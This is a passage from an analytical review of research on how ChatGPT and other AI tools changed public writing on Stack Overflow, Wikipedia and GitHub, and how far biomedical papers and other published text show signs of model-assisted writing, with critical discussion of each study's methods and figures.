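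A large $F$ is less conclusive than it looks. The threshold of 3 assumes that one week's departure from the line is unrelated to the next week's, which is rarely true of website activity. The researcher also chooses the date of the break, and if a share follows a gentle curve that began to bend in early 2022, two lines will fit it better than one wherever the researcher splits the data. The test therefore shows that the trend changed at some point, but not that it changed when ChatGPT was released or because of the release.

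For other results, the team used an interrupted time series, which separates a sudden jump from a gradual change:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2\,\text{Post}_t + \beta_3\,\text{TimeAfter}_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $t$ counts the weeks, $\text{Post}$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, and $\text{TimeAfter}$ counts the weeks since the release. $\beta_1$ is the slope before the release, $\beta_2$ is the immediate jump and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. Among questions with common tags (labels users attach to show a question's subject), the slope for the advanced share rose by 0.26 percentage points a week. This change adds up to 41 points over 156 weeks, about as much as the whole rise from 15% to 54%.

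The counterfactual here is the earlier trend, estimated from two years of data and extended for three. With no control group, this method counts anything else that changed the trend after November 2022 as an effect of ChatGPT. For example, if firms hired fewer junior programmers in those years, there would have been fewer beginners to ask basic questions, whether or not the remaining ones used a chatbot.

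### Well-documented subjects lost ground

Language models tend to do best on subjects with plenty of training text, so questions on those subjects should disappear first. Han and colleagues tested this by sorting the Python questions into 50 topics and following the ten most common and the ten least common topics from before the release. The top ten, which include loops and text-search patterns, fell from about 35% of all questions, while the bottom ten, which include testing tools and specialised databases, rose from about 8%.

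Some of this could happen without any chatbot, through regression to the mean. Topics that a researcher picks for being popular in one period tend to be less popular in the next, because some of them were unusually popular when they were picked. The team therefore repeated the analysis on data from 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift, which makes this explanation unlikely. The result also fits the finding by del Rio-Chanona's team that posting fell most for the most widely used languages. Among the 30 languages that Han's team compared, the number of questions fell more steeply for those that had more questions before the release, though this accounts for only 23% of the variation in the declines.

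However, a subject can be rare because it is new. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface counts as "data-scarce" because hardly anyone had used the tag before ChatGPT. Its share then grew nearly nineteenfold, from 0.008% to 0.150%. So chatbots raised the share of rare subjects partly by giving programmers a new subject to ask about.

The team also concludes that the decline in easy questions happened almost entirely in data-rich subjects. Its own estimates don't support such a sharp contrast. The slope for basic questions changed by −0.13 points a week among common tags and −0.11 among rare ones, and the slope for intermediate questions changed by −0.14 and −0.09. The team discounts the rare-tag figures because they are not statistically significant, but rare tags made up only about 0.2% of all tag use, so these estimates must be very imprecise. The team accepts that the advanced share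 of rare-tag questions rose by an extra 0.24 points a week. Since the three shares have to add up to 100%, basic and intermediate questions together must have lost about that much.

### A larger share of a much smaller total

A type of question can make up a growing share of all questions even as the number of questions of that type falls. The table below applies the shares from Han's team to the monthly question counts for all of Stack Overflow, which were 109,120 in November 2022 and 4,166 in December 2025.

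| Difficulty | Share before release | Share in week 156 | Questions, November 2022 | Questions, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 36,600 | 280 | −99% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% | 58,200 | 1,460 | −97% |
| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% | 16,400 | 2,200 | −86% |

The calculation is only illustrative because the team graded Python questions, while the counts cover every language. The starting shares also add up to slightly more than 100%. The averages for basic and intermediate questions leave 13% for advanced ones, and using 13% instead of 15% gives an 84% fall in advanced questions.

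The conclusion does not depend much on how well the model graded the later questions. Even if all 4,166 questions in December 2025 had been advanced, that would still be 75% fewer than the estimated number of advanced questions in November 2022.

The claim in the paper's abstract that "more complex, less common knowledge persists" is true only in comparison with easy questions. On these figures, about one advanced question remains for every seven in 2022, compared with one basic question for every 130. The paper also reports that question volume declined in all 30 languages, and that their combined volume was about 80% below its earlier trend by week 156. For a training corpus, the steep fall in the number of new posts on difficult problems matters more than their larger share of a much smaller total.

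### Longer questions in the first six months

Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, looked for similar changes in a much earlier period, using about six million posts from mid-2021 to May 2023. Like Burtch and colleagues, they ran a difference-in-differences analysis with the previous year as the control. Unlike an interrupted time series, this design accounts for seasonal changes.

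The average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 in the six months after the release, and the average answer grew from 20.5 to 22. Code in Python questions also got longer, by an estimated 21% of a standard deviation, or about a fifth of the ordinary variation in code length between questions. For questions as a whole, the estimated effect on length was just 6% to 8% of a standard deviation.

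A question can be longer without being harder, because someone who has already tried a chatbot may describe the failed attempts or have the chatbot write the question. Helic and Santos therefore also estimated difficulty, using a classifier trained on 2,360 exercises from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They found that questions shifted from easy towards medium, with no clear change in hard ones.

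The classifier did extremely well on LeetCode exercises held back for testing, but that result may be misleading. Each exercise appeared in the data several times, with solutions in different programming languages. Unless the researchers kept all versions of an exercise in the same set, most of the test exercises had also been used in training. LeetCode exercises are also self-contained puzzles, whereas people often come to Stack Overflow because a tool gives them an error they don't understand.

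Both studies find that easy questions lost share, but they differ on which questions gained it. Han's team found that intermediate questions also lost share and only advanced ones gained. The different grading scales may explain this, since a "medium" interview puzzle and an "intermediate" Python question need not be equally hard. The dates may also matter, because ChatGPT could handle simple problems in early 2023, and later chatbots could handle many intermediate ones too.

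Other research also finds a shift away from routine questions. In a working paper described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, Neha Sharma found that many routine coding questions appear to have moved to AI tools, while novel problems still need people. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (2026) found that the remaining questions were more complex and of higher average quality, according to Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research*.

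### Votes are a poor guide to quality

The finding of higher quality seems to conflict with the 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found no significant change in how users rated posts. In *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing*, INET Oxford takes this to mean that chatbots displaced both good and bad contributions.

Stable ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because votes depend on more than quality. A hard question about an obscure tool interests fewer people than a clear question about loops, so it may get fewer votes even if it is excellent. If chatbots drew away both careless questions from beginners and popular, well-written ones, average votes could stay the same while the mix of questions changed substantially.

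Timing also distorts vote scores, because older posts have had longer to collect votes. Helic and Santos saw average question scores fall by roughly half over the two years they studied, and answer scores by about 40%. The fall began before ChatGPT and did not speed up afterwards. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) point out in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* that the public data give only each post's total votes on the day of the download. In data that run to March 2024, a question from June 2021 has had nearly three years to collect votes, and one from May 2023 only ten months. Average scores would therefore fall over the period even if quality stayed the same.

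Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often the person who asked a question marked an answer as accepted. This measure relies on the judgment of one person, who may not be an expert, but it can be used to compare different kinds of contributor.

### People who asked and people who answered

The same team tracked 926,739 people who had posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release, following them through the year after it. About 95% had posted fewer than ten times, too few to show whether they consistently asked or answered questions. Of the rest, 11,324 had mostly asked questions and 20,650 had mostly answered them, where "mostly" means at least 80% of a person's posts.

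The team reports that people who mostly asked "shifted from asking questions to producing answers". Their average number of answers did rise at the release, but the paper's breakdown of who was answering does not fit that description. In this group, 2,802 people answered questions in both years, and their average barely changed, from 2.77 answers to 2.75. Another 4,506 people, who had averaged 1.83 answers, stopped answering. Only 611 started answering, and they averaged 2.36.

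If these averages cover each full year, the group wrote about 16,000 answers before the release and 9,100 after it, a fall of 43%. The average per person still answering rose from 2.2 to 2.7, mostly because the people who stopped tended to be those who had answered least. ChatGPT may have encouraged the 611 to start answering, but there was no general shift from asking to answering. The 43% fall does not measure ChatGPT's effect, because the team selected people who had been active in the first year, and some of them would have stopped anyway.

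People who mostly answered questions also wrote fewer answers after the release. The share of their answers that askers accepted immediately rose by about 2.3 percentage points, while the share for people who mostly asked questions fell by 2.0. These opposite changes can cancel out in an average over all posts, which is another reason stable ratings don't show that nothing changed.

The acceptance rate may be lower because more of those answers came from a chatbot. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, answer about 54,600 of the site's questions, then measured how similar in meaning people's answers were to the model's. When ChatGPT was released, answers by people who mostly asked questions became more similar to the model's, while the similarity hardly changed for people who mostly answered. The team says this is consistent with AI assistance but doesn't prove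 it. Stack Overflow also banned chatbot answers within days of the release, so the study can't separate the effects of the ban from those of ChatGPT.

### Are the experts leaving?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell by similar amounts among novices and experts. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, studied 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months and reached a more worrying conclusion in 2026. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users then left at a growing rate, steadily narrowing the gap.

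TechRadar's *'Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival'* reported that the best contributors "are leaving in droves". That overstates the finding, because a narrowing gap between the departure rates of experts and other users does not mean that experts were more likely to leave. For example, if 8% of ordinary users left every month while the rate among experts rose from 2% to 6%, experts would be leaving at three times their earlier rate but would still be less likely to leave than ordinary users.

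Ching attributes the departures to "signal compression". When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with a chatbot, people who spent years building their knowledge no longer stand out, and some stop contributing. This is plausible, but we can't tell from the dates when people stopped posting why they stopped. By then there were also far fewer questions for experts to answer, which alone could have driven many of them away, even if they cared about their reputation as much as ever.

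The two findings about experts can both be right. Del Rio-Chanona's team counted posts in roughly the first six months, so their data would barely show departures that sped up later. Posts by novices and experts could also fall by the same percentage for different reasons, for instance if novices leave while experts stay and write less.

The August 2026 study of seven Stack Exchange sites, by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University, points to newcomers instead. It covers the years 2016 to 2025 and does not include Stack Overflow. SmarterArticles gives these figures for the share of newcomers who were still active a year after arriving:

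| Communities | Before generative AI | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | −48% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | −24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | −26% |

Du and colleagues report that newcomers' retention fell further where a machine could more easily produce the knowledge involved and a user could more easily check it. Retention fell by 5.5 percentage points in the two code-heavy communities, 3.0 on the science sites and 1.8 on Cooking and Travel, which fits that pattern. In relative terms, though, Cooking and Travel lost slightly more than the science sites, so the clear contrast is between the two code-heavy communities and the other five.

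Chatbots probably did not cause the whole 48% fall either. If Cooking and Travel show what would have happened without them, newcomers' retention on the code-heavy sites would have dropped to 8.5% anyway. The actual 6.0% is 29% below that. The 29% comes from this simple comparison, not from the team's regression. It would be too low if chatbots also reduced retention on Cooking and Travel, which they may have done because they can help with recipes and itineraries. But the AI boom may also have brought people to the Artificial Intelligence site to ask a single question about ChatGPT and leave, which would make the estimate too high.

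Du's team found no significant fall in retention among people with ten or more recorded interactions. On the code-heavy sites, retention in this group fell from 57.7% to 54.1%. This may not contradict Ching's result, because ten interactions don't make someone an expert, and a high reputation on Stack Overflow usually takes years to earn. The small decline is also in the direction Ching reports, and sites this size may have too few regulars for a moderate rise in departures to be statistically significant.

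A community shrinks when too few newcomers replace the regulars who leave, even if regulars stay as long as they used to. Du's team mapped who answered whom on the Data Science site and found 70 users in the connected core of the network in 2019 and four in 2024. Some of that loss came before ChatGPT. After generative AI arrived, the median time to a first answer rose by two to five hours in all three groups of sites.

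## Do Wikipedia and public code show the same effect?

Wikipedia and public code have not shown the same effect so far. AI has drawn some readers away from Wikipedia, but no study has clearly shown that people edit it less as a result. AI seems to have increased the amount of public code and to be writing a growing share of it.

Part of the difference comes from how each site gets its text. On Stack Overflow, people have to write to get help, so the site misses out on new text when they ask a chatbot instead. Someone who looks up the population of Peru on Wikipedia writes nothing, so if they ask a chatbot instead, Wikipedia loses a page view but its text stays the same. Only edits to Wikipedia add to a training corpus, and volunteers make them for reasons other than getting an answer.

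### Twelve language editions

Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, followed twelve language editions of Wikipedia from January 2021 to January 2024. ChatGPT was available to most speakers of six of the languages: English, Arabic, Italian, Swedish, Urdu and Swahili. The other six (Russian, Farsi, Vietnamese, Uzbek, Amharic and Tigrinya) are spoken mainly in countries that had no official access for most or all of the period. For each edition, the team estimated how much activity changed after ChatGPT's release, allowing for a steady trend, the day of the week and the time of year.

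Page views rose in ten of the twelve editions. On average, they rose by about 15% where ChatGPT was unavailable and 8% where it was available. The paper describes the rises as consistently larger where ChatGPT was unavailable, which is too strong. Views rose more in Arabic (18%), where it was available, than in Amharic (15%) or Tigrinya (13%), where it was not, and they fell slightly in Russian, another edition without it. The averages also come from only twelve editions of very different sizes, and the team could not adjust for national events such as elections, which can move an edition's traffic by several percent.

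Edits show no such pattern. The estimates range from a 24% rise in Arabic to a 71% fall in Uzbek, a small edition where editing is sporadic. Tigrinya's 13% rise is probably a copying error, because its coefficient matches the one for page views to four decimal places. In English, the edition that matters most for training corpora, edits rose by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9% to +21%. The interval excludes a fall as large as Stack Overflow's 15%, but not one of several percent. It is probably too narrow, because edit counts on consecutive days tend to be similar.

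### Articles that ChatGPT could have written

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) looks for the effect within English Wikipedia. The researchers reasoned that readers need an article less if ChatGPT can produce something like it. They gave GPT-3.5 the titles of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and asked it to write an encyclopaedia entry for each. They then scored how close in meaning each entry was to the real article. Articles above the median score counted as exposed to ChatGPT, and the rest served as controls.

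Among articles up to six months old, the exposed ones lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the controls after the release. They also lost about seven edits a month, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 14 to a gain of less than one. For articles older than ten months, the estimated effect on edits was close to zero.

Even the seven edits may not be a loss. Edits to the exposed articles barely changed after ChatGPT's release, and the gap opened because people edited the control articles more. ChatGPT could still be responsible if both groups would otherwise have gained edits. But the analysis counts each article only while it is new, so it mostly compares new articles from 2022 with different new articles from 2023. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so articles about later news would tend to score as dissimilar and become controls. If people edited articles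 about 2023 news more, the study would show the same gap even if ChatGPT had no effect.

Editors also discuss articles and set rules on separate pages. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to article edits immediately after the release, with no lasting change in trend. The study used article edits as the control, so it cannot show whether those fell too.

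*When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the overall effects on Wikipedia editing as muted. It also cites estimates that a growing share of new articles contains machine-written text. A steady number of edits could therefore hide a fall in human writing, as with pasted answers on Stack Overflow. English Wikipedia's editors decided to block text from language models in March 2026, more than three years after Stack Overflow did.

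### Readers lost to search summaries

Wikipedia also loses readers who never open a chatbot. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, machine-written answers placed above the usual links, to all its users in the United States. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect using monthly referral counts from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and compares about half a million English articles with their German versions. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition live in countries where Google did not add the feature by default until 2025.

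From the five months before the launch to the eight months after it, average monthly search visits per article fell from 4,222 to 3,559 in English, or 15.7%, and from 624 to 557 in German, or 10.8%. Relative to German, the estimated effect on English articles is about −5.5% (0.843/0.892 − 1), roughly a third of the raw fall. A separate comparison with French articles gives −4.8%. Together the two estimates imply a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

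The five-month baseline is short and doesn't include a summer, so if English traffic always dips more than German traffic when American schools close, the method would count the difference as an effect of AI Overviews. The researchers calculate that the German result holds only if the two editions' trends diverged after the launch by no more than 40% of the largest divergence before it. But many of the visits came from people who never saw an Overview, which lowers the estimated effect. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

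Fewer visits to Wikipedia could still lead to fewer edits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite earlier research suggesting that a larger audience gives contributors more reason to write. If so, editing would fall some time after reading does, and studies that stop in 2023 would miss the decline.

### Code in countries with and without ChatGPT

Programmers share and jointly develop much of the world's open-source code on GitHub. Quispe and Grijalba used GitHub's quarterly figures for 120 countries where ChatGPT was available at launch and 27 where it was not. They measured pushes (uploads of one or more changes to a project), repositories (projects) and developer accounts, each per 100,000 people. They estimated ChatGPT's effect with ordinary and synthetic difference-in-differences.

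| Per 100,000 people | Baseline | Ordinary estimate | Synthetic estimate (standard error) | Synthetic estimate as a share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 742 | +899 | +646 (146) | +87% |
| Repositories | 1,098 | +1,657 | +205 (134) | +19% |
| Developers | 527 | +579 | +52 (46) | +10% |

All three ordinary estimates are statistically significant, but the only significant synthetic estimate is the one for pushes, and a rise of 87% is hard to believe. The problem is probably that the researchers measured growth in the number of pushes rather than as a percentage. Suppose a country with ChatGPT starts at 1,000 pushes and a country without it starts at 100, and both grow by 50% for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The first gains 500 and the second gains 50, so ordinary difference-in-differences would give 450 pushes as the effect of ChatGPT. The synthetic version's weights reduce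 this error, but they can't remove it if growth sped up everywhere after 2022. The reduction probably explains why the estimate for repositories shrinks from 1,657 to 205.

The period the estimate covers is also unclear. The paper describes 13 quarters of data, ending in early 2023, but reports 2,352 observations for 147 countries. That is 16 quarters per country, which would run to the end of 2023.

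### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI cut off ChatGPT users in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the Italian authorities banned the chatbot over data privacy, and restored access on 28 April. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept access throughout, so they can serve as controls.

The first study of the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output on GitHub fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), they found no systematic short-run effect on productivity.

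*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It compared GitHub users in Italy with similar users in France and Portugal, using 88,022 accounts in all. During the four-week ban, Italians' code contributions fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group, and afterwards they returned to their earlier level. The fall was largest among the newest users, at 15%. But according to Bonabi and colleagues, Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper found that less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. Both teams studied the same event on the same site, so their opposite results are a reason not to rely much on either.

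The team's measure of knowledge sharing is more relevant to displacement. It adds up code reviews, reports of bugs and other issues, and discussions, all of which people write in public for one another. If ChatGPT had displaced such writing, Italians should have done more of it once they lost access. They did 2.8% less, with a confidence interval of about −9% to +4%, so there is no sign that public conversation came back. However, the measure contains little that resembles a Stack Overflow question, since two-thirds of the activity was reviewing other people's code and discussions averaged one per hundred users a week.

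After the ban ended, knowledge sharing rose to 9.6% above its level before the ban. Italians had ChatGPT before the ban too, so access alone doesn't explain the rise, though Bonabi and colleagues present it as the benefit of having ChatGPT. If access raised knowledge sharing, the ban should have lowered it and the end of the ban should have returned it to its earlier level, as happened with code contributions. They suggest that developers had spare capacity once ChatGPT returned, but this doesn't explain why developers had less spare capacity in February, when they also had ChatGPT.

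The rise may be mostly due to chance. Its confidence interval runs from just above zero to 20%, and only one of the four weeks after the ban differs significantly from the week before it. When the team split the projects by whether GitHub Copilot fully supported their programming languages, neither group showed a significant rise.

### Why a short ban is not a release in reverse

The ban may have ended too soon to show displacement. It lasted about four weeks, whereas the steady decline in Stack Overflow posts began about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Some of the later losses came from slow changes that could not reverse in a month, such as newcomers not staying and answers taking longer to arrive. Italian programmers also kept working on international projects with collaborators who still had ChatGPT.

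People also behave differently when they expect a tool to come back. A developer with a difficult problem could put it off for a few weeks or use GitHub Copilot, which the ban did not affect. When a tool is released permanently, people change their habits, and some forget about the forums they used before.

Some Italians may have kept access to ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs). If half of its users bypassed the ban this way, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean that actually losing access caused a fall of about 13%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that few people would have used VPNs in the first week, and they found similar effects in that week alone. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians' use of Tor, a network that can also bypass such blocks, rose on the first working day of the ban.

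We can therefore learn something from the Italian evidence about how much programmers depended on ChatGPT in spring 2023, but very little about whether years of access have reduced what they write in public.

### How much public code does AI write?

AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions by programmers in the United States at the end of 2024, according to Daniotti and colleagues' *Who is using AI to code?* (2026). A function is a block of code that does one job. The estimate is based on more than 30 million GitHub contributions by 160,097 developers. The figure was 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*.

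In an earlier version of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) explain how they trained their detector. They collected functions written in 2018, before capable code generators existed, and added some human-written examples from later years. They had one language model describe each function in English and another write new code from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by a machine, and they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. Given one function of each kind, it would rate the machine's as more likely to be machine-written about 96% of the time.

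The estimate also depends on the detector's error rates staying constant. To use invented rates, suppose the detector catches 90% of machine-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 29% of all functions, the true share is (0.29 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 28%. But if programmers have since picked up habits from reading AI code, so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of their functions, the true share is only 24%. As with "delve", the detector can mistake the work of a person influenced by AI for AI output.

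The data are also nearly two years old. More recent figures come from counting the marks that some coding agents leave on their work, so they miss AI code that people submit under their own names. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), the share of contributions with such marks across 5,682 widely used projects rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Amplifying (2026), a company that tracks coding agents, found marks on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on 1 December 2026. The shares differ partly because maintainers of critical software may be more cautious about AI, and partly because a pull request is a different unit from a function. None of these figures measures the total share of code written by AI today, but visible use has grown since 2024.

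Programmers can produce more code with AI while writing less of it themselves. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. If output rose from 100 to 103.6 and AI wrote 29% of it, people wrote the remaining 73.6, about a quarter less than before. This calculation is rough because the team measured output in contributions but AI's share in functions. The result also depends heavily on the 3.6% estimate. If output had instead risen by 87%, as Quispe and Grijalba estimate for pushes, people would be writing more code than before. The smaller figure is more plausible because the Italian study also found an effect of only a few percent.

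### Signs and sizes compared

The table compares these estimates with the one for Stack Overflow. In the two Italian rows, people lost access to ChatGPT, so a minus sign there means ChatGPT had been increasing the activity.

| Activity | Event | Study | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow posts | ChatGPT released | del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | −15% | −24% to −5% |
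| Edits to English Wikipedia | ChatGPT released | Reeves and colleagues, 2024 | +5% | −9% to +21% |
| Search visits to English Wikipedia | AI Overviews launched | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | −5.5% | −8% to −3% |
| GitHub pushes | ChatGPT released | Quispe and Grijalba | +87% | +48% to +126% |
| GitHub code contributions | Italy loses ChatGPT | Bonabi and colleagues | −6.4% | −10% to −2% |
| GitHub reviews, issues and discussions | Italy loses ChatGPT | Bonabi and colleagues | −2.8% | −9% to +4% |

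Only Stack Overflow shows a clear loss of public writing. That fits the idea that chatbots mainly displace text people write because they need an answer. Wikipedia's editors usually supply information rather than ask for it, and programmers publish code because they want the software to exist. Chatbots remove the need to ask questions in public, but they make code easier to produce.

Most of the estimates date from 2023, though, when Stack Overflow's estimated loss was only 15%. Nobody could have predicted from that figure that its questions would fall by 99% within four years. Similarly, the unclear result for Wikipedia's edits in 2023 doesn't show how much people edit it now.

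## How has the writing that people still publish changed?

Much of what people still publish now contains words typical of language models. By the end of 2025, most biomedical papers probably included at least some text that a model had written or edited. On Stack Exchange, the change up to early 2024 was smaller and very uneven. Words that models use much more often than people do became more common on some sites but not on others.

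Researchers can measure such changes across a large collection of documents even though they can't reliably tell whether a model wrote any particular one. Plenty of people wrote "crucial" before ChatGPT, so finding the word in one abstract doesn't show that a model wrote it. But if the share of abstracts containing the word jumps after years of slow change, something has changed how people write abstracts.

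### From excess words to a lower bound

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, took the idea from studies of excess deaths during the pandemic, which compare actual deaths with the number that earlier years would predict. They analysed 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, published between 2010 and 2024. For each word, they calculated the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022, then projected that share to 2024:

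$$q = p_{2022} + 2 \times \max(p_{2022} - p_{2021},\ 0)$$

If a word was becoming more common, the formula continues the rise for two more years. If it was becoming rarer, the formula keeps it at its 2022 level, which gives a lower, more cautious estimate of the excess. The team left 2023 out of the projection because ChatGPT might already have affected word use that year.

A word's excess is the gap between the actual share of abstracts containing it and the projected share. For "potential", the excess was 5.2 percentage points. If nothing else made the word more popular, a model must have helped write at least 5.2% of the abstracts in 2024. The true share should be higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "potential", and some of the abstracts it edited would have contained the word anyway. For rare words, the ratio of the two shares is more informative than the gap.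 For example, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected.

Counting a set of words gives a higher bound than counting a single word. The team found a gap of 13.6 points for abstracts that contained at least one of 291 rarer marker words, and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within". The team's lower bound for 2024 is the average, 13.5%.

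New research topics can't explain the excess words of 2024. They mostly add nouns for their subject matter, such as "remdesivir" during the pandemic. Almost all the excess words of 2024 were style words that could appear in a paper on any subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. Part of the rise could come from scientists who picked up the words from chatbots and then wrote unaided, though the team expects this effect to be much smaller and slower.

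### Why newer estimates are so much higher

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that models helped write 68% of abstracts and some part of 89% of full papers in December 2025. It used 1.2 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, a related collection. Only part of the increase since 2024 is real, because the method also changed. For 2024, the new method gives an estimate of 31% of abstracts, more than twice the earlier bound.

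The new method starts from a simple mixture. Let $\beta$ be the share of texts that a model helped write, $p_h$ the share of human texts that contain a certain word, and $p_m$ the share of model-assisted texts that contain it. The share of all texts containing the word is then

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m$$

which rearranges to

$$\beta = \frac{q - p_h}{p_m - p_h} \;\geq\; \frac{q - p_h}{1 - p_h} \;\geq\; q - p_h$$

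Nobody can observe $p_m$ directly, but it can't exceed 1, and setting it to 1 gives the smallest $\beta$ that fits the data. In December 2025, for example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against a projected 33%. The gap of 17 percentage points gives a lower bound on $\beta$ of 17%, but 0.17/0.67, or 25%, is a tighter bound. The gap is lower because it misses abstracts that a model edited but that would have contained "these" anyway.

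The team then looked for a set of marker words broad enough that almost every model-assisted text should contain at least one. Such a set brings $p_m$ close to 1 and the bound close to the true share, so the team treats its highest bound as an estimate rather than a minimum.

However, most human writing also contains a word from a set that broad, so small errors in the projection can change the estimate considerably. In countries where most people are native English speakers, 96% of papers contained a marker word in 2025. The team's estimate of 37% for these countries implies that just under 94% would have contained one if no one had used a language model. If the right figure were 95%, the estimate would fall to 20%. The method recovered the true share to within two percentage points in a simulation, but the simulation kept human vocabulary constant, so it did not test the three-year projection.

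The 89% also includes papers in which a model polished a single paragraph. The estimate was 40% for random 255-word passages from anywhere in a paper, 68% for passages from the Discussion section, and 32% for passages from the Methods. The share of passages is the better guide to what a training corpus contains, because a paper with one edited paragraph is still mostly human writing.

Other recent evidence points to widespread use of language models. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents in mid-2025 said they used them for help with writing. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million articles and reports that, between March 2023 and December 2025, marker words appeared 81.8% more often than projected. "Underscore" appeared 24 times as often as projected, while ordinary control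 words appeared 0.81 to 1.14 times as often as projected.

Estimates for individual countries are harder to interpret. Among full papers from 2025, they range from 28% for the United Kingdom to 85% for South Korea. People writing in a second language have more reason to use a model, but native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and removing the unnatural words. Kobak and colleagues had suggested this explanation for a similar gap in the 2024 abstracts.

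### Complaints, press releases and job postings

Marker words can also reveal model use outside science. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, tried to measure the vocabulary of model-assisted text directly instead of assuming an upper limit for it. They had a language model reduce texts from before ChatGPT to bullet points and then expand these into prose, which gave them human-written and machine-written versions of similar material. They then calculated what mixture of the two vocabularies best matched the texts from each later period.

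| Type of text | Estimated machine-written share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 16.5% | September 2024 |
| United Nations press releases | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |
| LinkedIn job postings, small firms | 5–10% | October 2023 |
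| LinkedIn job postings, all firms | 3–4% | 2023 |

When the team tested the method on mixtures with known shares, its estimates were off by less than 3.3 percentage points, but they were all too high. For press releases that contained no machine-written text, the method estimated that 2% to 3% was machine-written. The true shares for press releases and complaints may therefore be a few points lower than the table shows.

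There is more reason for caution about the result for job postings. The paper's summary gives a late-2024 figure of "nearly 10%" for small firms, but the data on job postings end in October 2023. According to the preprint by Liang and colleagues, the small firms account for only 1.4 million of the 304 million postings, or about 0.5%. For all firms, the estimate of 3% to 4% is not far above the 0% to 2% that the method found for the period before ChatGPT existed.

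The estimates also depend on how the researchers prompt the model that writes their examples. Holzwarth and colleagues point out that two teams used this kind of method on computer-science abstracts from early 2024, and one estimated 18% and the other 35%. A scientist who asks a chatbot to fix three sentences gets quite different text from one who asks it to write up bullet points.

Most of the estimates rose quickly in 2023 and then levelled off. Liang's team suggests that most people who wanted to use a model may have started by then, or that text from newer models had become harder to distinguish from human writing. These data can't show which explanation is right.

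### Marker words go out of date

A marker word can become rarer even as more people use models. In an invented example, models help write 20% of texts, and 10% of those contain "delve", so the word appears in 2% of all texts because of models. Two years later, models help write 60% of texts, but only 1% of those contain "delve", so that share falls to 0.6%.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found this kind of fall in 44 years of papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. Of 17 marker words, 11 were more than twice as common in 2024 as in 2021–22. By 2026, only six of the 17 were that common, and seven of the original 11 had fallen below their 2021–22 level. The changes in the papers' formality and variety of language did not reverse, which suggests that people had not stopped using models.

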